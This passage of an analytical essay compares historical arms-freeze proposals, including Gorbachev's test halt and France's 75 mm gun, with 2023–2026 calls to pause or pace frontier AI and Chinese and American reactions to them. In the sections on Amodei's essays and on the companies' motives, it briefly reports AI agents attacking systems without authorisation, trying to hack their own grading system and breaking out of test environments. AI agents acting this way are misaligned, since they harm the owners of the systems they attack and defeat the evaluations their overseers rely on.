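| Also take a costly step | 30 | 9 | 77% |

Given these numbers, the leader is right to become slightly more suspicious after the offer alone. If the proposer then makes the sacrifice, the chance that the offer is sincere rises to about 77 per cent, because sincere proposers are five times as likely as insincere ones to make it.

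The answer depends heavily on what the leader believes beforehand. A leader who at first thought only one rival in ten was sincere would lower that estimate to about 7 per cent after the offer and raise it to 27 per cent after the costly step. Two officials could therefore agree about what every action meant and still disagree about whether to trust the rival. A leader who is certain from the start that the rival is an opportunist will keep that belief whatever the rival does.

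The step must also be one that an opportunist would usually avoid. If four opportunists in ten would take it, the chance that the proposer is sincere rises only from 40 to about 45 per cent.

### Gorbachev's halt in nuclear testing, 1985–87

At the end of July 1985, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, although the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a few weeks after the first American test of that year. It had gone more than eighteen months without a test, during which the United States had carried out more than twenty.

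In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let American seismologists place instruments near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Its partner was a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, not the American government. The first station began recording that July. The agreement was a considerable change from 1963, when the superpowers settled for a partial test ban because they could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union.

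Reagan's officials gave several reasons for refusing to join the halt:

- The Soviet Union had tested intensively just before it stopped, so it could easily afford a pause.
- Small underground tests might escape detection, and the officials believed that some Soviet tests had already exceeded the limit of 150 kilotons in a treaty of 1974.
- The United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it needed tests to check them and to develop new ones.

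The first reason was strong in August 1985. An opportunist that had just finished a test series would have been nearly as willing to pause as a sincere state, so the pause warranted roughly the 45 per cent from the weaker example. This reason weakened with each extension, because Soviet weapon designers lost time and American designers did not. By the autumn of 1986, the pause and the foreign instruments together looked much more like the step that only one opportunist in ten would take.

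A sceptic could still have argued that an opportunist might have paused too, because a joint halt would have stopped American work on new warheads and on the nuclear-powered X-ray laser, one of the more ambitious ideas in SDI. If three opportunists in ten would have paused for eighteen months in the hope of such a halt, the chance that Gorbachev was sincere comes to only about 53 per cent. Reasonable officials could therefore have disagreed about his sincerity even late in 1986.

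The instruments dealt with only part of the second reason. They could help confirm that the Soviet Union was not testing, and their presence showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its territory. But there were no Soviet explosions to measure during the halt, so the instruments could not settle the dispute about earlier tests. Reagan had instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test. That might have improved monitoring, but it would not have stopped either side's programme. Outside the government, the Heritage Foundation wanted Moscow to accept adequate verification and comply fully with existing agreements before Washington made any new arms proposal.

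The third reason was that Washington wanted to go on testing for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, and would have wanted to even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely. This fits *Negotiating Primacy*'s finding that American policy in the 1980s left the country's strengths in high technology unrestricted. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that American officials misread Gorbachev.

Gorbachev's motives are easier to study now than they were then, though the evidence concerns his disarmament plan of January 1986, not the test halt. According to the National Security Archive, he saw the plan as a bold way to restart stalled talks, and thought Reagan might accept it because Reagan also wanted a world without nuclear weapons. His former aide Andrei Grachev adds that senior military and diplomatic officials had drafted the plan, so by adopting it Gorbachev "trapped" his generals into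 supporting deep cuts. A leader deciding whether the Soviet Union was sincere would have had to judge whether Gorbachev or these officials would control its policy.

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990. The United States kept testing warheads until 1992, but because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it is very hard to say how much the United States gained from those later tests.

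### France's artillery lead after 1899

The history of France's 75 mm gun shows, over a longer period, what a country with a lead in weapons gained by staying free to arm. In 1898, French leaders feared that Russia's proposal would deprive them of the gun. No freeze followed, and parliament's budget commission let the army spend the equivalent of 226 million francs on it.

France's advantage in artillery was large for several years. Until about 1905, according to Stevenson, many French and even some German observers thought France had the better artillery. When the two countries clashed over Morocco that year, the German war minister, Karl von Einem, admitted to the Kaiser that the French guns were still superior, and wanted to put off any showdown until Germany had replaced its own. Stevenson concludes that France's artillery helped to deter a German attack.

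By then Germany was catching up. In 1904 it had approved the FK 96 n/A, which combined the barrel, wheels and axle of the FK 96 with a new carriage that absorbed the recoil. The new gun fired perhaps half as fast as the 75 mm and had a range about a kilometre shorter, but it was easier to move and had a larger shield. Germany spent about 300 million marks on the change and completed it by the end of 1908.

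Germany also had more guns in each army corps. The French had expected a battery of four quick-firing guns to do the work of six older ones, so they had cut the number in each corps from 138 to 92. Germany kept six guns in each battery and had 144 in a corps. In 1909 France passed a law to raise its figure to 120 in peacetime and 144 on mobilisation. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, thought the law had restored French superiority.

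| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Reveals the 75 mm gun | Is committed to the FK 96, which has no recoil brake |
| 1905 | Still has the better field gun | Speeds up its change to the FK 96 n/A |
| End of 1908 | Has 92 field guns in each corps | Has 144, and is adding quick-firing light howitzers |
| 1914 | Still relies almost entirely on the 75 mm | Has howitzers for about a fifth of each corps's field artillery, and modern heavy guns |

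Germany gained most from howitzers. A howitzer fires its shells in a high arc, so it can hit soldiers in trenches and guns behind shields, targets that are hard to hit with a field gun like the 75 mm. Germany introduced a quick-firing light howitzer in 1908 and had already begun to build heavy ones.

French commanders saw the danger by 1911, but the army was slow to respond. Developing a light howitzer would have cost 80 million francs over several years. Parliament instead spent 500,000 francs on a metal disc that made the 75 mm gun's shells fall more steeply. In wartime the disc caused shells to fall short on French troops. A minister also cut an order for modern heavy guns from 220 to 36. Many officers still thought the 75 mm could do almost everything, so the gun's success probably made it harder to replace or supplement.

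In July 1914 the French parliament finally passed a large credit, including 404 million francs for artillery. The same week, a French intelligence officer told the German military attaché that Germany had an enormous advantage in heavy field guns. On 31 July, Moltke put Germany's lead in artillery first among his reasons for thinking the moment favourable for war. He also knew that French and Russian rearmament would soon reduce that lead.

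### Why this history does not settle the question

The value of the French lead changed over time. In 1905 it appears to have helped keep the peace. In August 1914 German howitzers did terrible damage to French troops in the hills of Lorraine and the Ardennes. A few weeks later, on the flatter ground of the Marne, the 75 mm guns helped save France from defeat.

None of these results shows what would have happened under a freeze, because that depends on which freeze the powers adopted. Kuropatkin's ceiling of three rounds a minute, if every power had accepted it, would have ruled out both the 75 mm and the FK 96. But a freeze on existing types, which the delegates at The Hague discussed, would have let France keep the 75 mm and held Germany to the FK 96. France might then have kept its lead longer than it did by racing, so Germany would have had good reason to refuse once it understood what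 the French had built.

Germany might also have caught up without violating the wording of such a freeze. Its new gun reused parts of the old one, and its name, in which "n/A" stood for "new type", suggested only a modification. Colonel Schwarzhoff had said that it was hard to tell an improved rifle from a new type, and it would have been just as hard with guns. A freeze on field guns would probably not have covered heavy howitzers either, and might have led Germany to build them sooner.

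Historians cannot observe how Europe would have fared with an arms freeze. Comparing refused offers with accepted ones does not solve this problem, because states tend to accept when they already expect to do badly in a race. A leading state's later decline therefore does not prove that it should have agreed. The United States lost its early lead in MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads) after passing up a full ban, but it could have ended up worse off under a ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke.

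A fairer test is whether a leader reasoned well from what it knew. French officials knew that other countries would copy the 75 mm gun and that France's advantage might be brief. In 1898 they had good reason to protect a gun they had just paid for, but a decade later they had less reason to assume it would still be enough.

### Taking an offer from a self-interested rival

A leader can gain from a freeze without thinking well of its rival. Suppose the leader gains 10 points if the rival keeps the freeze and loses 20 if the rival breaks it and gets a head start. If the chance that the rival will keep it is 40 per cent, accepting has an expected value of 4 minus 12, or −8, and the leader should refuse. At 77 per cent, the expected value is about 3, and the leader should accept.

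But the leader can also reduce what it would lose. If inspectors would catch a violation early enough to limit the damage to 5 points, accepting is worth 4 minus 3, or 1, even if the rival has only a 40 per cent chance of complying. The leader should then accept the offer although it thinks its rival will probably cheat. This is why Washington's doubts about monitoring were a better reason for caution in 1985 than its doubts about Gorbachev's character, and why his decision to let in foreign monitoring instruments deserved a serious answer.

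A proposer can also be self-interested without being an opportunist. A state that expects to lose a race wants the freeze to last, and one that is short of money keeps saving for as long as the agreement holds. Self-interest can make a state a more dependable partner than goodwill would, at least until its forecast or its finances change. Russia's assessment changed within months in 1898, when its war ministry decided it needed quick-firing guns after all.

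Austria-Hungary, the partner Kuropatkin first had in mind, might still have benefited from his deal, which would have spared both empires the expense of new guns. Instead, the Austrians bought the rights to a German design and fitted it with heavy bronze-alloy barrels that tended to warp. Russia re-equipped slowly and its gun often broke down, but it had finished by 1914, when Austria-Hungary had far fewer guns than it needed. A regular Austro-Hungarian infantry division typically had 42 field guns, compared with 54 in a German one.

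## Who has called for an AI pause, and from what position

Frontier AI is a newer test of the three views on who proposes a freeze. Companies as well as states are competing to develop it, and since 2023 scientists, employees and finally the heads of leading laboratories have called for development to stop or slow down. In 2026 "pacing" became the usual word for slowing AI development without stopping it.

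### What each view predicts

If the rivals that propose freezes are the ones falling behind, then China and laboratories with weaker models or less money would probably call for an AI pause. Countries with no frontier laboratory would probably be even more eager for one, because they cannot hope to win. A laboratory that is behind but gaining would probably not call for a pause, since it would have to stop before it caught up.

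If leaders propose freezes to protect a shrinking lead, the top American laboratories or the American government would call for an AI pause when their rivals are catching up. They would choose terms that don't restrict the areas where they are strongest. A leader that expects its lead to grow would keep racing.

If shared danger prompts calls for a freeze, we would expect those calls to follow alarming evidence and to come from strong and weak competitors at about the same time. We would also expect the people making them to accept limits on themselves.

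These predictions overlap, because a leading laboratory that asks for a slowdown just after a frightening accident might fear the technology or its rivals. To tell which, it helps to know whether weaker laboratories joined the call, what terms the leader chose, and who could have asked earlier but did not.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, eight days earlier.

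Many of the best-known signatories, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked at universities rather than at companies competing to build AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, but Elon Musk did. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and on 9 March 2023 he had registered a new company, X.AI, in Nevada. When newspapers reported the registration in April, critics accused him of wanting OpenAI to stop while he caught up.

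The terms of the letter give this charge some support, because a laboratory with models weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up. Musk's company released its first model, Grok, in November 2023. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have restricted it.

But Musk would probably have gained little from a pause, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk had also been warning about AI since 2014, before he had a laboratory to promote. He fits the view that people propose a freeze when they are falling behind, but he was one of thousands of signatories, and the institute had its own reasons for publishing the letter.

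Anthropic does not fit well with the view that developers who are behind call for a pause. Its first public model was weaker than GPT-4, which came out the same month, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not ask for a pause. He has since written that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. What he did also fits a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic was behind but expected to gain ground.

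In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They already believed AI could be extremely dangerous, so that belief alone cannot explain why they waited until 2026 to call for a slowdown.

### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories wanted to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former American national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, once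 a strategist for President Trump.

Like the Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons, this ban was a freeze at zero. Nobody had built superintelligence, so nobody would have had to give it up. The laboratory closest to building it would have lost the most from the ban.

The signatories came from both countries and from opposite ends of American politics, and most had no laboratory to protect. Their statement is therefore poor evidence for either view that ties such proposals to a competitor's rank. It somewhat supports the shared-danger view, but people outside a race can ask for a halt more easily than competitors can, because they face the same danger and have no profits to give up.

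### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request in an open letter, asking the US for a way to pace AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they might soon automate AI research. It warns that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support international work on the technical and political means of deliberately slowing automated AI research.

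They asked for the means to slow down later. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The signatories came from both leading and trailing companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, all from companies at the front of the race. The chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, which were behind, also signed. The shared-danger view predicts this mixture. But employees have no position of their own in the race, and those who commented on the letter did so in a personal capacity. Most of the 1,171 signatures are therefore evidence of what people inside the industry thought, and only those of the chief executives and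 chief scientists are much evidence of what a company wanted.

The timing also gives that view some support. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a response to a serious security incident at OpenAI. The signatories did not mention the incident in their statement, which is about automated research. Collecting more than a thousand signatures takes time, so the organisers may well have started before the news broke.

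### Amodei's call of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei himself called for a slowdown in an essay. It appeared a few days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

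His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

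1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

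Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported two days later that Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who head other AI companies, had backed his call. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were close rivals of Anthropic, while Musk's company, now called xAI, was behind all three. Support therefore came from both leading and trailing companies, but it required little of them, because nobody who endorsed the essay had to slow down before the others did.

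Amodei was open about his interest in staying ahead. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Churchill had been similarly open in 1913 that Britain was the stronger side when he offered his naval holiday.

### The plan of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) again rejected a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

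He proposed a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they licensed, would test the models.
- Evaluators working inside the companies would check their safety practices.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
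- The government could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic also acted alone, starting a trial of a 14-day waiting period and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

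Amodei thought a six-week pause in pretraining was a substantial sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the pause would use up almost half of its lead.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much lower figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). They estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they suspected this was slightly too low. The delay affected pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and Anthropic's other research could continue. They also estimated that a 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it as AI sped up its own development,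 would put off full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would put it off by about two months. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they were measuring different things. Customers buy finished models, so Anthropic can lose sales when a model is late even if its research hardly slows. The delay is some evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, but it barely slowed the race.

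### Whom Amodei's terms favour

Which side a proposed freeze favours depends on what it restricts, what it leaves free, when it starts, and who has just finished a programme. By these criteria, Amodei's plan has mixed effects on American companies and a much more one-sided effect on China.

Among the American companies, the waiting period would mainly restrict those with the most capable models. A company that was behind could keep using models no better than those its rivals already had, which is close to a catch-up clause. But risk assessments and inspectors would burden small laboratories more than large ones.

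Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators and trying out a waiting period, so a law would make its rivals do the same. It could also afford a delay. On 19 November, eleven days before the essay, it had completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion.

The timing was less favourable to Anthropic, because its delay began in November, when a law restricting its competitors was still a long way off. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that the Democrats, who were more open to such a law, would take control of Congress in January, but that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Anthropic was therefore giving up some time before it could be sure that anyone else would.

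An American law would not slow Chinese companies directly, so on its own it would help China catch up. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If American companies slow to nine months of progress a year, measured at today's pace, while Chinese companies still make twelve, the lead falls to six months after one year and disappears after three.

Amodei's position on chips changes this result. In January 2026 he wrote that China was "several years behind" in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". In November he also supported three bills on the subject: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

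If a shortage of chips also held China to nine months of progress a year, the American lead in the example would stay at nine months indefinitely. American companies would be slowed by law, and Chinese companies by being unable to buy enough chips. This would be lock-in, even though neither country had frozen anything. China would be in a safer race but unable to catch up, much as the Soviet Union would have been under the freeze Johnson proposed in 1964.

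Besides the controls, an American slowdown might itself hold China back. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow too, because they learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. If so, the United States would lose less ground by slowing down alone than the example suggests.

The result also depends on the size of the lead. Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. At the rates in the example, slowing down without chip controls would use up a six-month lead in two years and a twelve-month lead in four. But this is Amodei's own estimate, and it covers only models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that manufacturing, energy and engineering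 talent also matter. The United States could be months ahead in models, years ahead in chips and behind in some of these other areas.

### What governments have proposed

In late September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting, and adds that the government was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding.

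The accord allowed AI development to continue without a pause. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both countries deal with a shared danger without requiring either to slow down.

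China took a different approach in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. He wanted countries to coordinate their rules and share the technology more widely. A country that is behind may prefer sharing to a halt, because sharing narrows the gap, while a halt only keeps it from growing.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories included the United States, China, India and Brazil, as well as smaller powers, and most of them had no frontier laboratory. They warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together, but they did not call for a halt.

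The clearest calls for governments to pause AI development have come from private researchers. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

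### How well the predictions fit

The table shows how the main public calls changed as people closer to the front of the race began to make them.

| Date | Who asked | Position in the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, scientists, Musk | Mostly outside it; Musk was starting from behind | A six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, scientists, public figures | Mostly outside it | A ban on superintelligence until it was safe and had public support |
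| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees | Staff of leading and trailing companies | Tools for slowing down later |
| September 2026 | Amodei, backed by Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Heads of three leading companies and one behind | Slower progress, without a halt |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Head of a leading company | Waiting periods and power to block unsafe models |

People who were not competing to develop AI called for a complete halt. The heads of leading AI companies asked only for slower development, so none of their proposals was a freeze in the strict sense.

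#### Companies

The view that people call for a pause because they are falling behind explains Musk's position in 2023 fairly well, and perhaps his support for Amodei in 2026, but it does not explain why the most detailed proposal from any company came from a leading one.

Amodei's change of position seems to fit better with the view that leaders want to protect their lead. He saw no use in a pause when Anthropic was behind, and called for a slowdown when it was among the leaders. His plan would also keep the American advantage in chips. But under that view, a leader would ask for a slowdown when it expected to lose ground, and neither essay suggests that Anthropic expected to lose ground to its American rivals. By its own account, Anthropic gave up time when those rivals were only months behind.

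Shared danger is the explanation that best fits the calls of 2026. They came within a few months, from companies of different ranks, after AI research had sped up and agents had escaped control. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also connects the calls by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. This would explain why men who had signed a warning about extinction in 2023 waited three years to ask for a slowdown.

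The timing doesn't show whether fear or self-interest was the motive, because the progress that made AI more frightening also made a leading position in it more valuable.

Companies also have motives that states in an arms race do not. Caution can help a company compete. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in those practices when they lost recruits over them. Companies may break competition law if they agree among themselves to slow down, so a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would have to ask the government for help, just as a company that wanted to burden its rivals would.

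#### States

The US government preferred to keep racing rather than lock in its advantage through a freeze, and its voluntary accord did not limit how fast companies could develop AI. If the White House believed its lead would last, this fits John D. Maurer's narrower rule that a leader should avoid limits where it has a decisive advantage.

China's 2025 proposal gives little support to the view that countries call for a freeze when they are falling behind. If China expected the gap in chips to keep growing, it should have found a halt attractive, but Li asked for cooperation and access. China may have expected to catch up, or it may have doubted that the United States would ever agree to stop. The Bletchley Declaration also gives the view little support, because it did not call for a halt even though the smaller countries that signed it had the least to lose from one.

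The shared-danger view explains the behavior of states only slightly better than the other two do. The hotline shows that both governments saw some common risk, but it is far less than a slowdown. States usually act more slowly than companies, and the incidents that alarmed the laboratories were only a few months old.

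## How China, Washington and rival firms have read the AI proposals

Amodei presented slower AI development as protection against a shared danger. Chinese commentators mostly read his September 2026 plan as an attempt to protect an American lead, while senior American politicians thought a slowdown would put that lead at risk. Both could be right, because the Chinese commentators had in mind a slowdown that would hold China back, while the Americans feared one that China would ignore.

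### The Chinese government's answer

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that countries should develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. He warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern it, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In the remarks it reported, Guo neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, and he did not accuse the United States of protecting a lead.

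The Chinese government shared some of Amodei's worries. That month it published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and Beijing. But their priorities differed. Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Straits Times opinion column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that Beijing was less afraid of rogue AI agents than of people using AI to tear society apart.

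The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping urged that AI remain under human control when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted new curbs. The safeguards Xi wanted would not necessarily slow AI development.

### What Chinese commentators said

The experts interviewed by *Global Times* were much more direct. They were not speaking for the government, but a state-run newspaper chose to print their comments, so the comments are better evidence of what Beijing was happy for readers to hear than of its policy.

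Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, said that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". He thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of slowing down a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blamed a habit of zero-sum thinking. He said Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others, so they assume that any country that overtakes them will push them down.

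Ma was describing the view that leaders propose freezes to keep their lead. His argument works only if the American lead is shrinking and the slowdown also restricts China.

There is good evidence that the American lead in models was shrinking. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. In a commentary that month, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) pointed to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. It came fourth among 189 models tested by Artificial Analysis. But a small gap in test scores can represent many months of work, and Amodei put the American lead at six to twelve months.

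Amodei's terms would also have restricted China. He wanted Washington to tighten chip export controls and crack down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. He wrote that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it had spent years narrowing the gap.

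The commentators were less convincing about motives. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down", but two months later Anthropic delayed its next training run. Forecasters thought the delay would hardly slow its research, however. Li's explanation does not fit Anthropic well either, since the company's record share offering in November suggests it had little need to make excuses for its spending.

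Germany had similar suspicions about Churchill's naval holiday in 1912, as did the Soviet Union about Johnson's freeze in 1964. But both proposals came from governments that could have stopped their own programmes. Amodei could commit only Anthropic, and the US government did not want a slowdown, so China received no official American offer.

### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a much more alarming assessment of AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing the technology, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

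*Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in *Qiushi* carries more weight than an expert's comment in a newspaper, but it is not a government decision, and some readers may think it reflects only the journal's view. The editors were apparently comfortable with the warning, since they published it again on their website on 27 November, in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

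Qing's main complaint in the essay was that governments were too slow, since they can take years to agree on a single technical standard while AI changes constantly. Qing wanted to speed up governance, partly with the help of AI, and did not ask anyone to slow down, whereas Amodei wanted to slow the technology to give safety work more time.

Qing also objected to the unequal distribution of AI among countries. Citing the World Bank, the essay said a few rich countries accounted for 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of venture investment in AI. It also said that repeated export controls by "individual countries" had damaged the trust that major powers needed to assess risks together. A writer with these complaints is unlikely to want a halt that would preserve the present distribution. Baron Bildt of Sweden had a similar concern in 1899. He wanted to limit armaments, but not in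 a way that would stop his country halfway through modernising its army.

### Objections in Washington

Trump responded to Amodei during a visit to Ireland, the day after the essay appeared. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He accepted that some guardrails might be possible, but said that "negative forces", which he did not name, were warning of things that would not happen.

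Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built, but also said it was important to stay ahead of China. In 1898, French leaders similarly feared that Russia's proposed halt would make them lose their lead in field guns.

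If the United States and China slowed AI development equally, the United States would keep its lead. The objection that a slowdown would give up that lead is much stronger if China does not join, or joins and secretly cheats. Amodei accepted this, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an estimate by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that China was perhaps three to six months behind. If American companies alone cut their pace by a quarter, a three-month lead would disappear in a year.

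Bessent sounded more confident. In a clip played in a June episode of Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he called the United States an AI superpower and said "China is second". In November he said China was probably many years behind in chips. He and Sacks may both be right, since a country can be close in models and far behind in the hardware needed to run them. If the lead in chips is as large as Bessent thinks, the United States has some room to slow its model development without being overtaken.

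### Regulatory capture and the companies behind

Sacks had a different objection to the law that Amodei proposed in November. He called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Sacks was in effect applying the Chinese commentators' argument to American companies, casting Anthropic as the leader that wanted to hold back smaller laboratories. German politicians made a similar charge in 1907, when Britain, which had the largest navy, proposed limits on armaments.

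The charge fits the risk assessments and inspectors better than it fits the waiting period. Assessments and inspectors would burden small laboratories most, but a waiting period is an odd choice for a leader trying to hold back its rivals. Musk, whose company was behind, had supported Amodei's call in September. His support does not settle whether the charge is right, because he endorsed a general appeal, not the law that Amodei described two months later.

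Some Chinese laboratories were openly working towards the development that most worried Amodei. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies took seriously the prospect of AI as capable as people, but not yet of AI far more capable. If so, they would see a halt on automated AI research as a large sacrifice for little benefit. It would stop them just as they were about to start, and they would not share the fear that might justify it.

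### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

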